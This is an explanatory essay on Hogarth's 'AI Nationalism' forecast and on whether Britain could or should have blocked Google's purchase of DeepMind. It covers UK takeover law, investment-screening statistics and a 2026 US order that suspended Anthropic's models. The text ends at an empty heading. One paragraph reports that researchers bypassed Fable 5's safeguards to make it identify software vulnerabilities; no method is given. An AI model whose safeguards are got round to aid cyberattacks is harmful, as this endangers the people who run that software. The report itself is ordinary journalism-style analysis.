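# Ian Hogarth's 2018 essay "AI Nationalism" and the blocking of foreign takeovers of AI companies

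## What the essay argued, and how it was received

Ian Hogarth, a British technology investor, published the essay *AI Nationalism* on his personal blog on 13 June 2018. He predicted that governments would come to treat AI companies as strategic assets and compete with each other over AI. They would spend far more public money on it, favour their own firms and stop foreign companies from buying them. Hogarth called this coming period "AI nationalism". His main example was DeepMind, the London laboratory that Google bought in 2014.

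In 2018, five years before he took a government job, Hogarth was investing in AI companies. He had specialised in machine learning (the branch of AI in which programs learn from data) as a master's student and had co-founded the live-music start-up Songkick in 2007. For nine months before publishing the essay, he had given versions of it as a talk to researchers, investors, politicians and policy makers, and it still reads like a talk. It covers many topics quickly, and some of the larger steps in its argument rest on a single analogy.

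### From machine learning to an arms race

The argument depends on machine learning continuing to improve fast. Hogarth expected this because of recent results, especially DeepMind's. DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat a world champion at the board game Go in 2016 after training on 30 million moves by human experts. AlphaZero, which followed about 18 months later, learned only from games against itself and beat AlphaGo.

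Hogarth expected such progress to cause instability between states in three ways. Commercial uses would create huge businesses and destroy millions of jobs, so the country that invested most effectively might have the strongest economy. Cyberattack tools and autonomous weapons might give military supremacy to whichever country invested earliest. More general AI might also speed up science, which Hogarth suspected would be the most destabilising effect. He gave the example of a state whose lead in AI lets it build the first viable fusion reactor.

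Hogarth predicted that states would then act, and that AI policy would become the most important area of government policy. The essay supports this with the precedents of nuclear technology and oil. Both had civilian and military uses, and governments soon became the main actors in both and remained so. The parallel is loose, because in 2018 the expertise in machine learning sat with seven companies (Google, Apple, Amazon, Facebook, Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu), which by Hogarth's own account knew more about it than any state did. He also described how Google let a Pentagon contract lapse after more than 4,000 employees protested. That episode could count against the forecast, since a company had just turned down a superpower, or for it, since the refusal gave the government a reason to want more control. Hogarth drew neither conclusion and presented the episode only as a sign of tension.

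Hogarth argued that competition between states would produce an "arms race". He used the term mostly figuratively, for a contest in which the value each side creates depends partly on its strength relative to a rival. He saw a smaller, literal arms race within that contest, over autonomous weapons and cyberattack.

The last step in Hogarth's argument is that the race between states speeds up AI. McKinsey had estimated that the big technology companies spent $20–30 billion on AI in 2016, and Hogarth reckoned that states were spending roughly a tenth as much. He thought this could change abruptly. The Manhattan Project went from no employees in 1941 to more than 100,000 within three years. If Britain spent something like its annual defence budget of £45 billion on AI, instead of about £500 million over several years, and other states did the same, total investment might grow ten- to a hundredfold.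 Hogarth conceded that more money does not always bring more progress, but he thought it prudent to assume that it would, and that it would bring artificial general intelligence (a machine with something like the full range of human abilities) closer. The process would then reinforce itself, because rapid progress in AI is what starts the race in his argument.

He described a second loop, in which laboratories and governments would stop publishing some research to keep it from terrorists and rogue states. This secrecy would favour whoever was already largest.

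### Nine things a state can do

Hogarth listed the actions open to a government that wants to advance its interests in AI, roughly from the most common over the previous decade to the rarest:

1. Fund machine learning research and academic institutions.
2. Shape standards and regulation to suit domestic concerns and companies.
3. Subsidise venture capital, and so invest in the sector indirectly.
4. Invest directly in key companies.
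5. Become a major customer of domestic champions, as the Chinese state did with the company SenseTime.
6. Block foreign companies from acquiring domestic AI companies.
7. Block foreign investment in them.
8. Block partnerships between them and foreign companies.
9. Nationalise the most important ones.

Hogarth expected much more activity at the bottom of this list "over the next few years", and he made a stronger and a weaker version of this prediction. In the essay's opening summary, he predicted that governments would support national champions and block takeovers. Beside the list, he wrote only that political leaders would start to question whether to block, or even reverse, purchases of important AI start-ups. A parliamentary debate would be enough to make the weaker version true. It is fairer to judge him on the stronger version, because it belongs to what he called his central prediction,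 though he attached no numbers to either.

Governments could already take the sixth and seventh actions through foreign investment screening, a legal procedure in which they review a foreign purchase of a domestic company and may clear it, attach conditions or forbid it. Hogarth's chronology includes several cases. In 2016 Germany failed to prevent the €4.5 billion Chinese takeover of the robot maker Kuka. In 2017 the American screening committee, CFIUS, was stopping more and more Chinese purchases of technology companies. France announced in January 2018 that foreign takeovers of AI companies would need government approval, and two months later President Trump blocked the $117 billion takeover of the chip company Qualcomm.

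So in June 2018 the forecast extended a trend that was already visible. But most of these cases were driven by fear of China, whereas the buyer in Hogarth's main example was American. A government that stops a rival country's company from buying a robot maker would not necessarily stop an ally's. Only the French announcement, which covered foreign buyers in general, clearly suggested that a government might block a sale like DeepMind's.

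### Domestic champions and dependent countries

Hogarth's economic argument for keeping AI companies at home is based on the idea of a "domestic champion", a company that leads the world market in AI and has its headquarters in a given country. By his count, only the United States and China had any in 2018. This mattered for tax because the largest multinationals' effective tax rate had fallen from 34% to 24% since 2000, and they paid even less outside their home markets.

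Hogarth then borrowed an argument from Kai-Fu Lee, a venture capitalist in Beijing and a former head of Google China. In *The Real Threat of Artificial Intelligence*, a New York Times article of June 2017, Lee treated machines with general intelligence as a distant prospect and focused on what existing AI would do to jobs. Lee argued that it would eliminate a great many jobs while making the companies that built or adopted it enormously rich. In his view, governments would have to use high taxes to move much of that money to displaced workers, through a basic income conditional on retraining or community service.

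America and China could afford this because they would have the profitable companies to tax. Most other countries could not. Better products attract more users and so more data, which improve the products further and draw in talent, and Lee thought the two leaders were already benefiting from this cycle. Countries with growing populations would also have more displaced workers to support. Lee thought their one way out was to become economically dependent on whichever power supplied their AI, accepting welfare subsidies while its companies continued to profit from their people.

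Hogarth called this close to a new colonialism. He cited Zimbabwe, which had agreed in March 2018 to export a database of its citizens' faces to the Chinese start-up CloudWalk in exchange for the company's facial recognition technology. The example shows a poor country trading data for technology, but not the mass unemployment or welfare subsidy that Lee's argument depends on. Lee supported his prediction of job losses with a list of occupations, but did not estimate how many jobs would be lost or how soon. Neither Lee nor Hogarth explained why a country could not tax what foreign AI companies earn from its users. If it could, much of the dependence would go away without a domestic champion.

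Hogarth was more hopeful than Lee about what smaller countries could do, and went through the resources they would need:

- **Computing power.** The leading companies' costs ran to hundreds of millions of dollars, which a state such as Germany, Singapore, Britain or Canada could match.
- **Specialist talent.** Perhaps 700 people in the world could contribute at the leading edge of research, and Britain and Canada had far more than their share.
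- **General scientific and engineering talent.** If progress needs armies of competent engineers more than a few brilliant researchers, the advantage passes to the largest developed countries.
- **Neighbouring technologies**, such as semiconductors and perhaps quantum computing.
- **Political attention**, which in Britain was going to Brexit.

The second and third items are in tension, and Hogarth did not settle which matters more. If a few hundred people decide who leads, a government has more reason to keep a single laboratory like DeepMind British. The first item looks optimistic in hindsight, because being able to afford computing power did not mean that Britain would buy it. By 2023 the country had 1.4% of the world's computing capacity, according to figures that Matt Davies cites in a chapter on British policy for the AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the large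 technology companies.

Hogarth cited China as evidence that protection can work. He argued that two decades of protection had produced the only AI companies able to rival America's. But China also has a home market of more than a billion people, which none of the countries he was advising could match.

### What Hogarth wanted

Near the end of the essay, Hogarth wrote that he expected AI nationalism but did not welcome it. He called it "a dangerous path", especially while international norms were in flux. In the long run, he wanted AI to become a global public good, like GPS or the English language, managed by a non-profit body that represents all countries, something between Wikipedia and the United Nations. He saw OpenAI, then a non-profit laboratory, as a step in that direction. He also wanted laboratories to lead something like the Baruch Plan, the 1946 American proposal to put atomic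 energy under international control.

In the short run, Hogarth argued, a kind of "AI Patriotism" would probably be good for smaller countries such as Britain, Canada, Singapore and South Korea. He drew on George Orwell's 1945 distinction between patriotism, a defensive devotion to one's own place and way of life, and nationalism, the constant pursuit of more power. The stronger these countries were, he argued, the more likely the world would be to make AI a public good later.

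Hogarth's whole recommendation depends on that last claim, which gets very little support. He argues that strength would give Britain a credible seat when countries negotiate over AI. It may, but a country that has spent heavily on its own AI companies also has more to lose by handing the technology to a global body. Orwell's distinction is also of limited help because it concerns motives, and a blocked takeover looks the same to the buyer whether the government's motive was defensive or ambitious.

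Hogarth was more tentative about takeovers than his reputation suggests. He called Google's purchase of DeepMind "brilliant", thought Google had been an excellent parent, and doubted that DeepMind could easily have raised the money to stay independent. But he also found it hard to believe that Britain was not worse off for the sale. He asked whether the government should have blocked the purchase and whether there was a case for reversing it, but answered neither question. He named other British firms, including the chip designer Graphcore and the security company Darktrace, and observed that the government would at present do nothing if Google, Amazon or Tencent made them a multi-billion-dollar offer. He asked whether that was good for the average citizen, clearly implying that it was not. But he recommended that the government take steps towards "investing in and protecting" British AI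 companies and institutions, and set out no general rule against foreign sales and no test for which companies deserve protection or from which buyers.

Some later summaries present Hogarth's open question about what a government should do as a verdict on what Britain did. In the executive summary of the AI Now Institute's *AI Nationalism(s)* (2024), a collection of essays on industrial policy, Amba Kak cites him as one of the influential technology figures who fault Britain for giving away a real national champion. In support, she quotes his question about reversing the sale. Hogarth did regret the outcome, so her description has some basis.

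### What readers took from it

The first notice came within the week, when Matt Clifford called the essay "superb" and a "must read" in *Matt's Thoughts In Between*, a newsletter on technology and politics. Clifford had discussed the idea in earlier issues and was among the people Hogarth thanked for comments, so he was not a detached reader. He was struck by the prospect of "AI client states", his label for the dependent countries in Lee's argument, but disagreed mildly about British politics. Hogarth had written that the Labour leadership cared more about railways than about DeepMind. People close to that leadership had told Clifford that it was seriously interested in radical technology policy, which made the nationalisation of DeepMind at least conceivable under a Labour government. Clifford also pointed out that the Baruch Plan, Hogarth's model for cooperation, had failed.

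Wider coverage discussed the AI race between countries but not the blocking of takeovers. The Next Web's *Expert predicts ‘AI nationalism’ will change geopolitical landscape* (2018), published on 26 June, presented the essay as a warning of an American and Chinese duopoly that would make other countries choose a sponsor or band together. It mentioned neither DeepMind nor blocked acquisitions. In *The birth of AI nationalism*, published in the New Statesman the following April, Spence (2019) wrote that Hogarth's prediction "does not appear to be an exaggeration", citing Vladimir Putin's remark that whoever dominates AI will rule the world and new national strategies in Canada, France and India. These are decent evidence that leaders had begun to talk as Hogarth expected, but they have no bearing on whether governments would forbid a sale.

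The Russian International Affairs Council's *AI Nationalism and AI Nationalization Are ahead*, written after August 2018, did address takeovers, listing limits on mergers and acquisitions among the likely consequences. It credited Hogarth's essay with immediately popularizing the term "AI nationalism". It was much more pessimistic than Hogarth, describing a third world war as the most likely outcome of the AI race.

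Davies, writing for the AI Now Institute in March 2024, gave the most favourable later judgement of the essay, finding that it "has proved prescient" because talk of an AI arms race had become mainstream and technological sovereignty had become a theme across British politics. But Davies thought this talk had misdirected British policy, and called Hogarth's question about DeepMind "misframed". American venture capital had been so involved in DeepMind from early on, and DeepMind's ambitions were so close to Silicon Valley's, that Davies found it unclear whether the company had ever been independent. Hogarth had himself noted that DeepMind's first investors came from Silicon Valley and Hong Kong. For him the owner's nationality still matters a good deal, while Davies would rather ask what kind of AI a country wants and whom it benefits.

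Meanwhile, the meaning of the term changed. Aaronson (2025), in *The Dangers of AI Nationalism and Beggar-Thy-Neighbour Policies*, treats it as a problem of trade policy, alongside protectionism, subsidies and export controls, which is fairly close to Hogarth's meaning. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a study of US congressional hearings, credits Hogarth with coining the term but uses it for the belief that American companies are building technology that promotes their country's culture, values and interests. Hogarth was writing about what states do, and he sympathized with countries that had no such companies.

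### The charge of zero-sum thinking

The sharpest criticism of the idea came in 2021 from Kerry Mackereth (now Kerry McInerney), a gender studies researcher at Cambridge. In *How does AI reproduce and reinvent old nationalist projects?*, she argued that AI nationalism appears mainly as arms-race rhetoric, which presents AI as a zero-sum game whose winner dominates everyone else economically, politically and militarily. She warned that this rhetoric encourages unsafe development and mutual suspicion, and might even lead to cyberattacks or attacks on AI researchers.

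Mackereth's deeper claim was that the rhetoric gets its force from older ideas about race. European empires had used their machines as proof of racial superiority, and she argued that talk of leading in "intelligence" inherits some of that history. In her view, American warnings about China also revive the "Yellow Peril", the old Western picture of Asian people as a threat to civilisation, and treat conflict between the two countries as inevitable. She said she was not defending the Chinese government's AI policies, and she condemned its persecution of the Uyghurs.

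Her main example was the 2021 report of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, in which the commission, an American government body, called the competition with China a contest of values. She cites Hogarth once, for a definition, and misdates his essay to 2017, so it is unclear how much of her criticism applies to him.

The racial part of Mackereth's criticism mostly does not apply to Hogarth's essay. Hogarth described Chinese policy as a strategy that had worked, and wrote of his respect and affection for both China and America, having lived in both. He wanted Britain to be able to stay independent of either country. Nothing in the essay treats China as an alien civilisation. His worry about a new colonialism overlaps with Mackereth's concern about empire, although he applied it to both American and Chinese companies.

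The zero-sum criticism is harder to dismiss, though the essay does discuss ties across borders. Hogarth quoted Jeff Ding, a researcher on Chinese AI policy, on the "positive-sum aspects" of AI development. Between 2016 and 2017, Chinese-backed equity deals with American start-ups rose from 19 to 31, and American-backed deals with Chinese start-ups rose from 5 to 20. Foreign shareholders also owned large parts of Tencent and Alibaba. Hogarth acknowledged that viewing everything in terms of states is a weakness, and he defined the arms race in a way that made value only partly relative.

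Hogarth then set the point aside. He believed the instability would be so great that it would force states to put their own citizens ahead of internationalism. He had some reason to expect the ties to weaken, since his chronology recorded Washington's growing readiness to block Chinese investment. Still, the cross-border evidence does not change his forecast, and the rest of the essay uses the language of supremacy and races. Mackereth objects to what such language does once it circulates, whatever its author meant. The coverage of 2018 and 2019 supports her to some extent, since it repeated the idea of a race and left out the shareholders.

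Cambridge's Bennett School (2026) has since made a related objection without the argument about race. It argues that the arms-race metaphor harms every country other than the United States and China, because it makes national interest look like a matter of picking a side. Hogarth wanted countries not to have to pick a side, and his use of the metaphor made that harder to see.

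## Would Britain have gained by blocking the sale of DeepMind?

Google bought DeepMind in January 2014 for £400 million. DeepMind had no revenue, and its best-known result was a program that taught itself to play old Atari video games. AlphaGo came two years later. The sale fell after DeepMind's first success and before its big ones, a moment Hogarth called "a critical inflection point". That is a good time to buy a company, and a government has little reason to notice the sale. In his chapter for the AI Now Institute, Matt Davies records that the government made no formal statement. DeepMind came up in Parliament just once that year, in a July House of Lords debate on research spending.

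### What the law allowed in 2014

Hogarth asked whether the government should have blocked the sale, which assumes that it could have. Under the Enterprise Act 2002, the relevant law, a takeover normally had to pass a size test before a minister could intervene. According to the explanatory notes to the *National Security and Investment Act 2021*, Britain's present screening law, a takeover passed if the company for sale had a British turnover above £70 million, or if the merger created or increased a share of at least 25% in the supply or purchase of some good or service in Britain.

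DeepMind plainly failed the turnover test. It is harder to say whether it met the share test, because the authorities had wide freedom to choose what to count. When Google bought the price-comparison site BeatThatQuote, the Office of Fair Trading (2011), then one of Britain's merger authorities, found the site's turnover too low but claimed jurisdiction because the two companies together had 30–40% of online advertising, although the purchase had added less than five percentage points. Two months before the DeepMind sale, the same office cleared Google's purchase of the Israeli mapping app Waze. That deal qualified for review because it gave Google more than 25% of turn-by-turn navigation software, according to PYMNTS's *UK OFT okays Google takeover of Israeli mapping app*.

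In both cases Google was buying a company that supplied something Google also supplied. DeepMind had no product. Spark Therapeutics, an American firm that the drug company Roche was buying in 2019, also had no sales in Britain. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which had taken over merger control in 2014, counted the people in Britain working on treatments for the blood disorder haemophilia A. The two firms together had 40–50% of them, and the merger added 5–10 percentage points. Slaughter and May's *The wolf in sheep's clothing* calls this part of an "expanding interpretation" of the test. If an authority had counted machine learning researchers in the same way, and Google already employed some in Britain, the DeepMind sale might have met the test. But the Spark decision came five years after that sale, so it could not have been a precedent.

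A minister would also have needed grounds under the Act. The OECD's *Public Interest Considerations in Merger Control* (2016), a note in which British officials explained their own system, lists three: national security, the plurality of the media and the stability of the financial system. It records six interventions on national security grounds, all involving defence or aerospace companies between 2004 and 2009. DeepMind was a laboratory whose software played Atari games, and its buyer came from an allied country, so the sale looked nothing like those cases.

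Ministers could add a new ground for intervening in a takeover with Parliament's approval. They had done so once, in 2008, when they added financial stability and used it to let Lloyds take over the bank HBOS despite competition concerns. After Pfizer tried to buy the drug company AstraZeneca in 2014, some people proposed adding research and development, but two years later no government had done so. Even if one had, DeepMind would have had to pass the size test.

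In October 2017 the government admitted to Parliament that it could not scrutinise the sale of some smaller businesses whose ownership was critical to national security (Hansard 2017). Akin Gump's *New UK Regime for National Security and Infrastructure Investments*, a law firm's briefing, gives the example of Imagination Technologies, a British technology company that fell outside the thresholds when a Chinese-backed buyer announced a bid. So Britain very probably could not have stopped the DeepMind sale without first changing the law, and Hogarth's question makes more sense as one about what the law should have been.

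That law was already changing when Hogarth asked the question. On 11 June 2018, two days before the essay appeared, the turnover threshold fell from £70 million to £1 million for companies working on military and dual-use goods, quantum technology or computer processors. The last category probably covered Graphcore, one of the firms Hogarth thought the government would do nothing to keep. The government added AI companies to the list only in July 2020.

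### What British ownership might have added

Davies illustrates DeepMind's importance with Britain's share of citations in the top 100 recent AI papers, which was 7.2% with DeepMind and 1.9% without it. The company therefore accounted for almost three quarters of Britain's share. But Google already owned DeepMind when those figures came out in 2023. They show the value of having the laboratory in London, which Britain got despite the sale. Blocking the sale would have been worthwhile only if British ownership had brought something more.

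Blocking the sale might have kept the company's top job in Britain. ThePrint's *London’s DeepMind loss leaves a very bitter taste* (2026), a column from the Bloomberg news service, argues that a company's big decisions are made where its chief executive works, that other well-paid jobs tend to end up nearby, and that this pool of talent attracts more businesses. An independent DeepMind might also have listed its shares in London.

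Hogarth's reasons went beyond economics. He wrote that many of the deepest thinkers on artificial general intelligence expected it to come from King's Cross, the London district where DeepMind works. If there was even a modest chance of that, tax receipts and share listings matter far less than which government the laboratory answers to. This is the best argument for a block, though it depends on a forecast that very few ministers would have accepted in 2014.

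Hogarth's economic argument for a domestic champion is also hard to reconcile with his hope that DeepMind would eventually become an international non-profit. Such a body would not be a domestic champion, because it would answer to many governments and have no corporate profits for Britain to tax. Britain might still have gained from hosting it.

### Who would have paid for independence

Hogarth estimated that DeepMind would have had to raise close to half a billion dollars between 2014 and 2018 to carry out a similar plan alone, which he called "a tall order". Investors were offering sums like that to companies without revenue by 2018, but mostly not in 2014. DeepMind would also have needed computing power. According to Davies, it gave access to computing power as a reason for choosing Google, which had a great deal of it.

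Blocking the sale would not have given DeepMind the money or the computers. The government of the time was cutting budgets, and Davies describes its support for technology as mainly tax relief. DeepMind would probably have either turned to American venture capital, which would have brought back much of the foreign ownership, or done its research more slowly. Staff are most of what a buyer pays for in a company without products, and Google could still have hired DeepMind's researchers one by one, since merger law covers the purchase of companies but not job offers.

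So blocking the sale could have worked only if the British government or British investors had also committed a lot of money. Hogarth's other idea, buying DeepMind back, would have cost even more. He guessed at prices of $5 billion, $10 billion and $50 billion, and doubted that even a very high price would persuade Google to sell it to a rival.

Blocking takeovers can also harm companies that nobody has tried to buy yet. People who fund a start-up usually expect to get their money back through a sale or a stock market listing. If the government may forbid the best offer, they are likely to pay less for their shares at the start, or invest elsewhere. The British note to the OECD makes a similar argument, warning that broader tests could make it harder for the country to attract foreign investment and could invite lobbying over individual deals. It does not estimate how much investment would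 be lost. It also draws on an article by two senior officials of the competition authority, who had an interest in keeping the system they ran.

How much this matters depends on how often ministers would block a sale. If investors see a one-in-ten chance that the government will block the best offer, and expect the next-best to be half as large, they should value a future sale 5% lower, which would hardly change who gets funded. If ministers blocked every American bid and the next offer were again half as large, the loss would be 50%. The worry is therefore a good argument against a general ban on foreign buyers, but a much weaker one against blocking a single exceptional sale. To block only exceptional sales, though, someone in government would have had to recognise DeepMind as exceptional in January 2014.

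Governments can also take the milder step of allowing a sale in return for promises. The Bloomberg columnist notes that Pfizer offered commitments to the British government during its failed bid for AstraZeneca, and that SoftBank promised to add staff in Cambridge when it bought the chip designer Arm in 2016. The columnist thinks little of such promises because most expire or leave room for evasion. A promise to keep DeepMind's leadership in London for, say, five years would have changed nothing, since Google kept it there for twelve years without one.

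### What 1% of Alphabet would be worth

The same column tries to estimate Britain's loss. Google's parent company, Alphabet, was worth about $400 billion when it bought DeepMind and has since gained roughly $4 trillion in value. The columnist supposes that DeepMind accounts for only 1% of Alphabet's current value and concludes that it would rank in the top quarter of the FTSE 100, the index of the largest companies on the London Stock Exchange.

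One per cent of $4.4 trillion is $44 billion. The column converts the £400 million price to $540 million, so on this supposition DeepMind is now worth about 81 times what Google paid. At the January 2014 exchange rate, the price was nearer $660 million and the multiple is about 67. Some of this increase reflects the rise of Alphabet as a whole, which became 11 times as valuable over the same period. If DeepMind's owners had put $540 million into Alphabet shares and kept them, they would have about $6 billion.

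The $44 billion is not an estimate of what an independent DeepMind would be worth. The 1% used to calculate it is made up. The columnist admits that it is hard to say how much of Alphabet's growth is due to DeepMind, and the true share could be several times higher or close to nothing. That share is also the contribution of a laboratory that had Google's computers, money and billions of users. Without them, DeepMind would have had to rent computers and find its own customers. It might have failed, or it might have become far more valuable than $44 billion if independence had pushed it to sell products earlier.

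The sum also leaves out the cost of reaching that value. Google has been paying DeepMind's bills since 2014, and an independent company would have had to sell new shares to pay them. If those sales had left the original owners with a third of the company, their part of the $44 billion would be under $15 billion, and some of those owners were not British. Britain's gain would have been smaller still, consisting of the part that belonged to British shareholders plus whatever tax the company paid.

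The columnist does not conclude that Britain should have stopped the sale. The columnist grants that Alphabet's money and expertise helped DeepMind grow, and that DeepMind might have struggled to keep up its research culture for so long on its own. The columnist instead proposes encouraging British investors to put more money into British companies, so that founders have less reason to sell. That addresses DeepMind's reasons for selling to Google more directly than a veto would.

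### DeepMind under Google

DeepMind ran as a separate entity within the group for several years, with little visible sign in London of Google's ownership. In 2023 Google merged it with Google Brain, its other main AI lab, to form Google DeepMind. The merger formally ended DeepMind's separate existence, but Demis Hassabis, the co-founder who had led it from the start, ran the combined unit from London. The Bloomberg columnist describes the result as a British takeover of Alphabet's AI from the inside.

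That arrangement was ending in August 2026. Hassabis was giving up the chief executive role for one that left him more time for science, and Alphabet was abolishing the post. The new leader, Koray Kavukcuoglu, had joined DeepMind before the sale but works in Mountain View, California, and holds another position at Alphabet. The Financial Times, which the column cites, reported "shockwaves" in the King's Cross office.

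This partly supports Hogarth's argument. Britain kept the leadership for twelve years because Google was willing to leave it there, and nobody in London had a say when Google decided otherwise. But an independent DeepMind could also have moved. According to the column, British companies that move their main share listing to New York sometimes move their headquarters and senior staff there too. A company with mostly American investors and customers would have had plenty of reasons to do the same.

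DeepMind's success may also have done some harm to the rest of British AI. Ministers often claimed that Britain ranked third in the world, based on measures that relied heavily on research citations, most of them DeepMind's. Davies argues that this way of judging success led policy "down a blind alley". It drew attention away from how few ordinary businesses used AI and from the country's shortage of computing power, which pushes British firms to sell. On this view, treating a foreign-owned laboratory as the national champion hid the weakness of the independent ones. The figures are consistent with that but do not establish it, because the government might have spent just as little on computers without DeepMind's success to point to.

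### The American order of June 2026

Hogarth's argument reflects a fear that a country without its own AI companies depends on decisions made elsewhere. The American government made such a decision on 12 June 2026, when it ordered Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order applied inside and outside the United States, even to Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not check its users' nationality quickly enough, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. Its other models stayed available.

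The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed some of Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities. According to Global Government Forum's *US forces Anthropic to shut down latest AI models* (2026), the administration feared that Chinese or Russian intelligence services might use the models and that others might use them for cyberattacks. Anthropic replied that weaker models could find the same flaws. The order was the first export control directive the American government had used against an AI company, according to Computer Weekly's *US suspension of Anthropic models prompts AI sovereignty calls*. The official in charge of export controls later told Congress that there had been no review by other agencies and that none was necessary, according to S&P Global (2026).

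Britain asked for an exemption, but a source close to President Trump gave the request "zero chance", according to a Telegraph report cited in The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*. The article also describes hospitals, financial firms and government researchers losing a tool they had built into their work. They cannot have built it in very deeply, because Anthropic had released Fable 5 only three days before the order, and its older models still worked.

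The order lasted less than three weeks. On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again, so for a few days it did treat American and foreign users differently. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that access returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter against the technique in the Amazon report and promised the government earlier access to future models for testing. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) criticised the "recurring flip-flopping".

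The practical damage to Britain was therefore small, but the episode showed that an American official can withdraw a model from British users overnight, even though Britain is an ally. Having a laboratory on British soil offers little protection, because an order to Google on the same terms would have forced it to lock Google DeepMind's British staff out of models they had helped to build. A British-owned DeepMind with a competitive model of its own would have given ministers an alternative, which is the most convincing argument for blocking the sale.

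A British-owned DeepMind would have given Britain only partial protection from American restrictions, since it would still have trained its models largely on American-designed chips, which the American government can also restrict. When the House of Lords debated the order on 16 June, the crossbench peer Lord Tarassenko asked for a publicly funded British model, at a cost of "millions of pounds, not billions of dollars". According to Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the minister replied that sovereignty meant more than controlling models. The minister said that Britain should make things other countries cannot do without, and that the government was putting £1.1 billion into AI hardware and £500 million into British AI firms. The minister added that the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, had been able to examine both of Anthropic's models before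 their release. That access depended on the company's goodwill. In September, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, Anthropic did not give the institute its next model, and British officials worried about a "wider protectionist shift" among American technology companies.

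## Have governments blocked takeovers of AI companies since 2018?

Governments were already blocking technology takeovers when Hogarth wrote, so not every block since 2018 counts in his favour. Besides Kuka, Qualcomm and the French announcement, his chronology included the United States stopping a Chinese company from buying Aixtron, a German maker of chip equipment used in American weapons systems. But none of these firms was mainly an AI company, and American officials worried about Singapore-based Broadcom's bid for Qualcomm mainly because a weakened Qualcomm might have left mobile networks to China's Huawei.

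Blocking the DeepMind sale would have meant forbidding the sale of a company whose main business is AI, and forbidding a sale to an ally's company on the grounds that AI is too important to lose. Both would have been new. China has since done the first, but there is no clear public case of the second.

### How a British review works

The National Security and Investment Act, in force since January 2022, gave British ministers most of the power they lacked when Google bought DeepMind. Their powers under the Act depend on how much control the buyer gains, not on how much the company being bought sells. AI is one of 17 listed areas of the economy in which a buyer may need approval before completing a purchase.

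According to the UK Government's *Check if you need to tell the government about an acquisition*, the thresholds are more than 25%, more than 50%, and 75% or more of a company's shares or votes. An investor who goes from 20% to 30% crosses the first threshold. Going from 30% to 40% usually crosses none, but going from 40% to 55% crosses the second.

The buyer notifies the government, and officials check that the form is complete. They then have 30 working days to clear the deal or "call it in", which means examining it in depth because they reasonably suspect a risk to national security. According to the Cabinet Office's *National Security and Investment Act 2021 Annual Report 2024-2025* (2025), a call-in starts another 30 working days, which the government can extend by 45, and by more if the buyer agrees, not counting time the parties take to answer formal questions. The government then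 either clears the deal or makes a final order, a binding decision that attaches conditions, forbids the purchase or unwinds it. In the year to March 2026, the typical deal that ended in a final order took 122 working days from notification, or nearly six months, according to Clifford Chance's *NSIA Annual Report 2025-26* (2026).

If a buyer completes a notifiable purchase without approval, the purchase is legally void and the buyer may face civil or criminal penalties. The government identified 42 potential offences of this kind in 2025–26 but penalised none, and accepted assurances that the buyers would not do it again.

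Officials can also call in deals that nobody notified, including smaller stakes that bring "material influence" and purchases of intellectual property. They cannot call in deals completed before 12 November 2020, which rules out the DeepMind sale. A government that wanted to reverse that sale would need a new law or Google's agreement.

If Google were buying DeepMind today, it would have to notify the British government and wait for approval. But the National Security and Investment Act lets ministers intervene only over a risk to national security, and much of Hogarth's case for keeping AI companies at home was about tax and jobs.

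### What Britain has blocked

In the year to March 2026 the government received 1,324 notifications and called in 60 deals. It made nine final orders, eight imposing conditions and one prohibiting a deal. None concerned the AI sector. Baker McKenzie's *United Kingdom government publishes the fifth annual report* (2026) puts AI's share of call-ins at 7%, compared with 21% the year before and 15% the year before that. Those shares amount to about four, twelve and six deals respectively.

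The previous year's figures had seemed to fit Hogarth's forecast better. The Cabinet Office associated AI with ten (29%) of the deals it cleared after a call-in, and Mondaq's *UK NSIA regime 2024-2025 trends* links AI to three (18%) of the 17 final orders. These counts overstate AI's role, because one deal can belong to several sectors, and a defence contractor that also develops AI would appear under both. Sixteen of the 17 orders only attached conditions, and the other required the owners of a chip company to sell.

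BCLP's *UK Investment Screening* (2026) counts eight prohibitions between January 2022 and September 2026, including purchases that the government unwound:

| Year | What was for sale | Buyer's link |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Licence to Manchester University's vision sensor | China |
| 2022 | Pulsic, chip-design software | Hong Kong |
| 2022 | Newport Wafer Fab, a chip factory | China |
| 2022 | HiLight Research, chips for optical networks | China |
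| 2022 | Upp, a broadband network | Russia |
| 2024 | FTDI, a chip company | China |
| 2025 | Versarien's graphene assets | China |
| 2026 | TTG, communications for public services | China |

None of these was the sale of an AI company. The Manchester licence comes closest because it covered machine-vision hardware, but no company was changing owners. The University of Manchester's *SCAMP Vision Sensor* describes a device that does its computing inside the pixels of the image sensor, so it can output, for example, a map of movement instead of a picture. Beijing Infinite Vision Technology wanted to develop and sell products based on it, but the UK Government (2022) blocked the licence.

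All eight buyers had links to China, Hong Kong or Russia. In the Upp case the buyer was not under sanctions, but according to RWK Goodman (2025), ministers feared that the Russian state could put pressure on the buyer's ultimate owners.

Law firms that follow the Act often call it country-agnostic, and Clifford Chance points out that buyers linked to Britain received five of the nine final orders in 2025–26. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because one buyer can count under several countries. The company that bought FTDI, for example, was formally British but had investors affiliated with the Chinese state.

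The call-in figures are more informative. *It's that time of the year again* (Mitchell, Daniel and colleagues, 2026) reports that Chinese-linked buyers made up 2% of accepted notifications and 30% of call-ins. BCLP puts American-linked buyers at 28% of accepted notifications and 23% of call-ins. Relative to their share of notifications, Chinese-linked buyers were therefore called in roughly 15 to 25 times as often as American-linked ones (the range is wide because the 2% is rounded). What Chinese-linked buyers try to buy may explain some of that gap, but probably not all of it.

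Britain sometimes imposes conditions on American buyers but still lets them buy. For example, the American company IonQ's purchase of Oxford Ionics, a quantum computing firm, is on the government's list of final orders but not its list of prohibitions. A&O Shearman's *Business as usual* describes typical conditions, such as requirements to keep certain capabilities in Britain, rules on corporate governance and controls on data. These resemble the commitments Pfizer offered in its bid for AstraZeneca, except that breaking a final order is an offence.

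### The companies Hogarth named

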